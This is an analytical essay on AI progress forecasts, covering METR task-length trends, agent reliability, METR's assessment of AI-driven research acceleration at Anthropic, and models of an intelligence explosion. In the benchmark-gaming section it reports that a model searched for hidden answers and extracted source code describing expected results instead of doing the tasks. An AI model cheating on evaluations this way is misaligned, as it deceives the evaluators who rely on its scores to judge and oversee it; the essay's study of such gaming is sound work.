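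The drop suggests that the errors are mostly random. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% even if it had to get each question right five times in a row. If it slipped at random 3% of the time, its score would fall to about 86% (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), which is much closer to the real result. Random slips are easier to fix, for example by checking the answer again, but they add up quickly in long tasks. An agent that made an uncorrected mistake in 3% of steps would complete a 20-step task only 54% of the time.

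### Messy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, but most jobs have neither. METR's researchers rated how messy each task was, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with the results for the messier half, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. The models in that data date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date. But METR's later work also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer runs tests on it.

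Newer evidence points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI has published figures from inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

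| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if somebody can spot its failures quickly. Some top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

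*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with METR's trend. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the 80% task time horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implies.

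Part of this gap comes from the choice of 80%, as a rough calculation shows. If the tasks in OpenAI's two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's kind of curve through both points gives a 50% time horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. So OpenAI's agents may have improved at almost METR's pace in the length of task they can do about half the time, but hardly at all in the length they can do dependably.

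The 80% result is fragile because it comes from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If the agents had completed 36% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% figure would not have grown noticeably. Some tasks staff assign may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's comparison also uses estimates of METR's figures that he derived from Epoch's index, not METR's own measurements.

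Still, Naam seems right about the level. The 50% figure is about two hours on OpenAI's work and about a week on METR's tasks, a gap of nearly twentyfold. Anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will automate real research has to explain how AI will close that gap.

### Seeing, moving and learning on the job

AI is much weaker at tasks that depend on sight. In January, METR (2026) estimated that task time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. Models have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes 72.6% of tasks on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. But sight remains a weak point. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning time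 helped much less with images than with text.

Robots lag further behind. In January METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models had a task time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which would be a large step up. Slow progress in robotics matters more for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work, than for forecasts of superintelligence.

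A large gap in ability need not mean a long delay. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, at very different levels. If one field is 40 to 100 times behind another but improves at the same rate, it is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. Reaching the other's current level would take 19 to 24 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or 37 to 47 months at one every seven. Equal rates are doubtful for robots, because they can't practise millions of times a day as a coding model can.

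Learning on the job is harder to assess, because the best-known tests don't measure it. In METR's tasks, both the person and the AI start with no knowledge of the project. A person who stays on a project for six months learns how the code works, whom to ask and which mistakes to avoid. Today's language models generally don't change between tasks, so they have to save what they learn in notes and reread them later.

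Good notes may help AI agents a lot on large projects. Cotra points out that AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so a team of them could document its work far more thoroughly than any human team does. But Cotra also thinks that large projects benefit a lot when everyone has a feel for the whole project, which written records don't fully capture. A useful test would be to give an AI the same job for several months and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first.

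### Extrapolating the trend

If task length doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the target divided by the current length and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *D* × log₂(target / current)

Going from an illustrative current figure of 24 hours to a target of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's work year, requires an 83-fold increase, or 6.4 doublings. That would take 23 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 45 months if each takes seven.

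METR's latest figure, about a work week, can be read as 40 hours. A work year is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower. Counting from November 2026, AI would reach a work year in July 2028 or early 2030. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
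|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two work weeks) | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6,000 hours (three work years) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
| 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

An error in the current task length affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true length today is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a work year shifts by about four months, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. A doubling time of seven months instead would delay that date by 20 months.

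The doubling time could also keep shrinking. METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that speeds up without limit. Since then the doubling time has fallen by almost half, so a single steady rate no longer describes the whole record. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI would reach tasks that take a work year in 16 months instead of 20, and tasks of every length within 36 months, because 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 36. No real process grows without limit in a finite time, so a forecaster who assumes accelerating growth has to say what will eventually stop the acceleration.

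The choice of data matters even more. The rough estimate for OpenAI's own work is 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, AI would reach the work year in 49 months, near the end of 2030, which is more than two years later than METR's figures imply at the faster rate.

### Why the extrapolation can mislead

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar puzzles. Neither test can show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. Test designers replace such tests with harder ones, mostly choosing tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, as METR says of its own tests. That choice partly explains fast progress on new tests.

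Percentages are also a poor basis for extrapolating a trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius are. The *Remote Labor Index* rose by 39 percentage points in 13 months, but another 39 points might need much less progress or much more, depending on how hard the remaining projects are. Task length avoids the ceiling at 100%, but Fithian's result shows that its units vary in size too.

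Companies can train models for the test, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, many of them about cybersecurity or training AI models. A model trained on similar material might solve one or two more tasks, which would raise its score considerably. Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes looked for hidden answers instead of doing the work, for example by extracting source code that described the expected result. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's task time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

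The most serious problem is that tests favour work that a computer can check, which is also the work that reinforcement learning improves most easily. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up. METR's suite has the same bias. If gains transfer well to work that can't be checked quickly, the short dates in the table are reasonable for a wide range of cognitive work; otherwise, they apply only to software and mathematics. The improvement on freelance projects suggests that at least some of the gains transfer, but the weak evaluation designs suggest that not all of them do.

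Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with AI's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should take longer. A longer task may contain more steps of the same difficulty.

The forecast date also depends on how long a task AI is required to complete. Cotra doubts that many tasks are a year long. Most large software projects look more like several tasks of a few weeks joined together, so AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Kokotajlo has used both three years and one year as the task length required for automating coding, and that difference alone moves the date by six months at the faster rate and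 11 months at the slower.

No task length on METR's scale corresponds to superintelligence. The scale measures tasks by how long they take skilled professionals with about five years' experience, while a superintelligence has to be much better than the best people in every field. The scale also works only for tasks that someone can do. Before November 2026, nobody could have said how many hours a human expert needs to settle the Riemann hypothesis, because none had done so.

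## How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress could be faster than any trend fitted to past data predicts. Until recently, outsiders could judge how large that share was only from what AI companies chose to publish. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic drew on eleven weeks inside the company, and most of the dispute since then has been about how much of Anthropic's faster progress is due to AI.

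### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the work of a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

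Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could list but not describe the kinds of evidence it had seen: intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

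### The index behind the 1.9-fold estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can rank models tested on different benchmarks. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could place unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

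METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier rate.

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, including how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Across alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

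When METR added other developers' models to the data, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration wasn't real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 may be the better figure for Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, so 1.4 deserves nearly as much attention as 1.9.

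Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Newer, unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic published with an earlier model, to 1.9. But a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could still be exaggerating the change of pace.

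### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Under the 1.9-fold estimate, AI would then account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of 1.72, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts.

This calculation combines a 1.9 average over the year from October 2025 with an 80% share that applies only to the end of that year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year must have been lower than 80%. But if the pace was still rising in October 2026, AI's contribution by then could have been larger than 1.72.

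METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. The case that AI contributed rests more on judgement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

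For now, AI is mostly helping people do research, not replacing them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. The model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but METR thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

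### Why researchers must speed up more than progress does

Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes a researcher's own work. It has to be much larger than the resulting speedup in research progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose an experiment takes one week to write and two weeks to run. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the total falls from 21 days to 14.7, so each experiment finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but that takes more chips, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

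Ryan Greenblatt's model, set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts numbers on this:

research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45

Here computing power is measured relative to its normal growth, so it equals 1 if that growth continues as before. Better algorithms supply about two thirds of AI progress in this model, and larger training runs supply the rest. If training runs keep growing as before, then

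pace of progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

A labour uplift of 4 raises research speed to about 2.1 times its baseline and the pace of progress to about 1.75 times. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. These results depend heavily on the exponents, which Greenblatt chose by judgement. He finds labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 with an exponent of 0.3.

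Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a higher figure by similar reasoning. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9.

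Cotra adds an effect that Greenblatt's simple version leaves out. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. In the past, companies made up for this by hiring more staff and buying more chips. If staff and chips grow only as fast as before, the uplift has to keep rising to sustain a doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may be about 10.

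An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is an extraordinary claim about any workplace. It is more than a team of ten would usually add in place of each researcher, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

### What staff report and what their code suggests

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, the average answer from staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this fits the estimate of 10 surprisingly well. In Greenblatt's model, however, a 12-fold speedup in people's work would make progress 2.9 times as fast, far more than METR found. Either returns to research have fallen steeply, as Cotra's argument implies, or the poll answers are much too high.

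The speedups reported in the polls are probably too high. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its early-2025 study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, and METR (2026) still cites this gap as a reason to be sceptical of surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done, and they may count all the time it would have taken by hand as time saved.

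Controlled experiments can no longer easily measure the speedup from AI. METR (2026) tried another experiment in which programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, but many refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people who gain most from AI, which would make it underestimate the speedup.

Anthropic's code output provides a check that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, calculates that this implies an uplift of about 2.8, the square root of 8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half. The result barely changes if coding and other work are closer complements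 or closer substitutes than this formula assumes. If AI helps most with unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Some of the extra code may be padding. By a rough estimate from METR's early-2025 study, programmers with AI wrote 1.8 times as many lines for the same job. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2, but any help with reading, planning and analysis would raise it. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

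The table puts these estimates through Greenblatt's model, assuming that computing power for experiments kept to its trend and ignoring diminishing returns.

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Research speed | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff survey, as Tadepalli reads it | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's code output, spring 2026 (Kwa) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
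| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Tadepalli argues that even an uplift of 7, which Tadepalli had used in an earlier post to explain METR's result, has absurd consequences. Tadepalli calculates that, under the model, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

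OpenAI (2026) asked its own researchers a similar question and published the results in *Research acceleration*, the survey that Tadepalli relies on. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, either answer implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3.

The 1.3 figure measures improvement over GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model that was already useful, so it leaves out part of AI's total benefit. That baseline is roughly right for explaining a speed-up that began around then, but it means the figure can't be compared directly with polls about AI's total effect. Researchers may also dislike the idea of trading colleagues for software, which would lower their answers. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is somewhat above 1.3, but not by much.

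This criticism weakens Cotra's argument more than METR's. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of just under 4 would raise the pace by a factor of 1.72, before any diminishing returns. Uplift could plausibly have grown from Kwa's figure of 2.5 in the spring to nearly 4 by October, since Anthropic's code output had been rising fast. But if Anthropic's researchers gain no more than the 1.3 that OpenAI's report, something else must explain most of the acceleration, because an uplift that small could not produce anything close to METR's result.

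### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's leading candidate is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a separate quantity. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as its earlier trend implied, Greenblatt's model gives a 1.24-fold rise in the pace of progress without any help from AI.

Anthropic also had a strong reason to add chips. If AI lets researchers write experiments faster, each researcher can use more chips. One researcher METR interviewed described being "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and computing power. A company in that position would probably change how it allocates its chips.

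In a second post on 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated how this would divide the credit. If Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments by the same factor as AI increased its researchers' output, then under Greenblatt's formula 55% of the joint effect would come from AI and 45% from computing power. Of the 80% that METR credits to AI, 44 percentage points would be due to AI itself and 36 to computing power.

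The weak point is the assumption that each extra chip costs as much as the last. A company that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers, so the cost probably rises. A rising cost would have discouraged Anthropic from adding as many chips, which would make AI's share of the credit larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, though, that share returns to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold each time the number of chips doubles. Some increase seems likely, but one that steep seems less likely, which would put AI's share somewhere between 44% and 80%.

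METR may have been counting differently, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them worth having, then neither the uplift nor the extra chips would have existed without AI, and it is fair to credit AI with both. But a forecaster needs to separate the two, because a speed-up that depends on moving ever more chips to experiments will slow down when few are left to move. A speed-up from better ideas and code can continue with a fixed supply of chips, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this kind of feedback loop.

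METR reported that it saw no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next twelve months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) counts the absence of obvious bottlenecks among METR's most important findings. That finding is compatible with Tadepalli's account, since a company that can keep adding chips won't run short of them. Anthropic redacted the details that might decide between the two.

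### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, says that the median researcher went from modest use of coding agents in January to using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. By then agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

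These figures measure activity. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to rise less than these figures do. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the cause is unclear. Tadepalli finds the same ambiguity at Anthropic.

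Google DeepMind's recent success is harder to explain if AI uplift decides which company leads. Six months earlier, Tadepalli and others had dismissed DeepMind as a contender, partly because they expected stronger internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its new Gemini 4 models then did very well on benchmarks. According to Tadepalli, the company's own results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If DeepMind could catch up despite having weaker AI assistance, such assistance may matter less than METR's report suggests.

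DeepMind's return is weaker evidence than the argument about chips. DeepMind can draw on Google's enormous supply of computing power, and a company that is behind can learn from what its rivals have already shown to work. Anthropic and OpenAI may also still be ahead with models they haven't released, as Tadepalli concedes. DeepMind's return counts against the view that one company's lead in automated research will soon put it out of reach, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic is moving faster than it did in 2025.

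### What an outsider can conclude

An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers. METR found this with every method it reported, though the least favourable showed only a slight increase, and its staff had seen supporting evidence that they couldn't publish. How much AI contributed to the increase is much less certain. The next table applies the two estimates of AI's share to METR's two main estimates of the pace.

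| Estimated pace of progress | AI's effect if its share is 80% | AI's effect if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.18 |

Forecasts built on a factor of 1.7 therefore use the highest of the four. Readers have some reason to trust METR's judgement, because METR saw the redacted evidence and Tadepalli did not. But Cotra, who works at METR and accepts its conclusion, had not seen that evidence either, so Cotra's agreement adds an argument about how to interpret the numbers but no second check of the evidence.

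There are reasons to trust METR's independence. It controlled its own methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. It also admitted that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check might not have answered Tadepalli's question, but it would have given outsiders some information about how Anthropic used its chips.

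Anthropic's redacted public account of how much AI was speeding up its research gave a different impression from the private version because it left out uncertainty in both directions. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also said privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a review of that report, METR (2026) thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

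Anthropic has since accepted part of METR's conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the findings matched his own view, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. On 10 November the company announced, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The announcement doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

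The result comes from one company's records, so it can't be extended to the rest of the industry. It also doesn't show that AI is improving at the same rate on open-ended work, or that faster research would lead quickly to superintelligence. The estimated pace should become easier to check as Anthropic releases the models METR counted, or later ones. If public scores keep rising at nearly twice the old rate through the first half of 2027, a one-off jump will no longer be a credible explanation. To find out how much of the faster pace is due to AI, outsiders would also need to know how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown.

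## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take

Estimates of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence range from a few months to several decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up and whether the gains would carry over to work largely unrelated to AI.

### What experts have said

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts how soon superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty.

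The 75% depends heavily on who took part. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on AGI, and their median estimate for thirty years was 90%. The 29 who came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers had a median of 50% for thirty years and only 5% for two years.

The 2023 survey's answers were similar, at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. On a straight line between those points, the chance reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI. The survey also described an argument for a short gap, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress speeds up more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts even that 20% as some support for the idea.

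Answers to these questions have barely changed since 2016, although the forecast date for HLMI has moved more than a decade earlier. Probably few respondents had thought hard about what comes after HLMI.

Metaculus users expect a much shorter gap. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months by the summer or autumn of 2026. Weakly general AI is an easy milestone, which should make the gap longer, so Metaculus users and the surveyed researchers disagree even more than these figures suggest.

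The AI Futures Project expects the shortest gap. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a 60% chance within three years. The project's model, run with his own settings, had produced 26% and 43%. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, in many of the futures they considered likely, only months would pass between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI).

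### The feedback argument

The gap could be short because AI can improve AI. A company that automates its research can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and whenever its software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more of them. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh these effects with a formula from the economics of innovation:

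d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given number of chips can do, and *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

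The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes six months and *λ* is 1. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers share the work. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

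| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12 | 44 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with historical estimates, which average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start. They accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows whether a 500-fold gain is possible before that happens.

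If *r* is barely above 1, progress accelerates very slowly. With *r* at 1.07 and the table's other assumptions, a tenfold increase in pace would take about ten years and require 51 doublings, far more than software could plausibly provide. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) similarly argues that explosive growth in the whole economy might take many decades to show if the feedback is close to the threshold.

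An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee a long gap either, because automation could produce a large jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies employ only thousands. If the jump cut the first doubling from six months to one, five doublings would take just over seven months, even with *r* at 0.8. Progress would slow throughout, but it might reach superintelligence before the slowdown mattered.

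### How large *r* is

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers and compared it with efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1, while the other two were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

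Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in language models. The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more chips, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from larger training runs, which would make *r* too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* too low. They also track the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using the model.

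Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. They put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1 a year in continuous terms, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, with two thirds of the weight on computing power. Those figures imply an *r* slightly below 1:

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A newer estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates gains in efficiency, which let AI run on less compute, from gains in capability, which let it do more kinds of research task. Tadepalli argues that both are necessary because no number of first-year computer science students could replace one of the best AI researchers. In the model, progress from efficiency alone stalls on the tasks that still need people, while capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving less compute for each.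 An intelligence explosion therefore requires the returns to both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure is best read as a sign that we don't know whether one would happen, because it depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments never limits research.

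### Fixed computing power and slow training runs

All the estimates from paper counts fall below 1 if chips for experiments are limited. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of what research produces and labour for one third. If only labour grows, *r* must be multiplied by a third, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, the range would be about 0.7–1.0.

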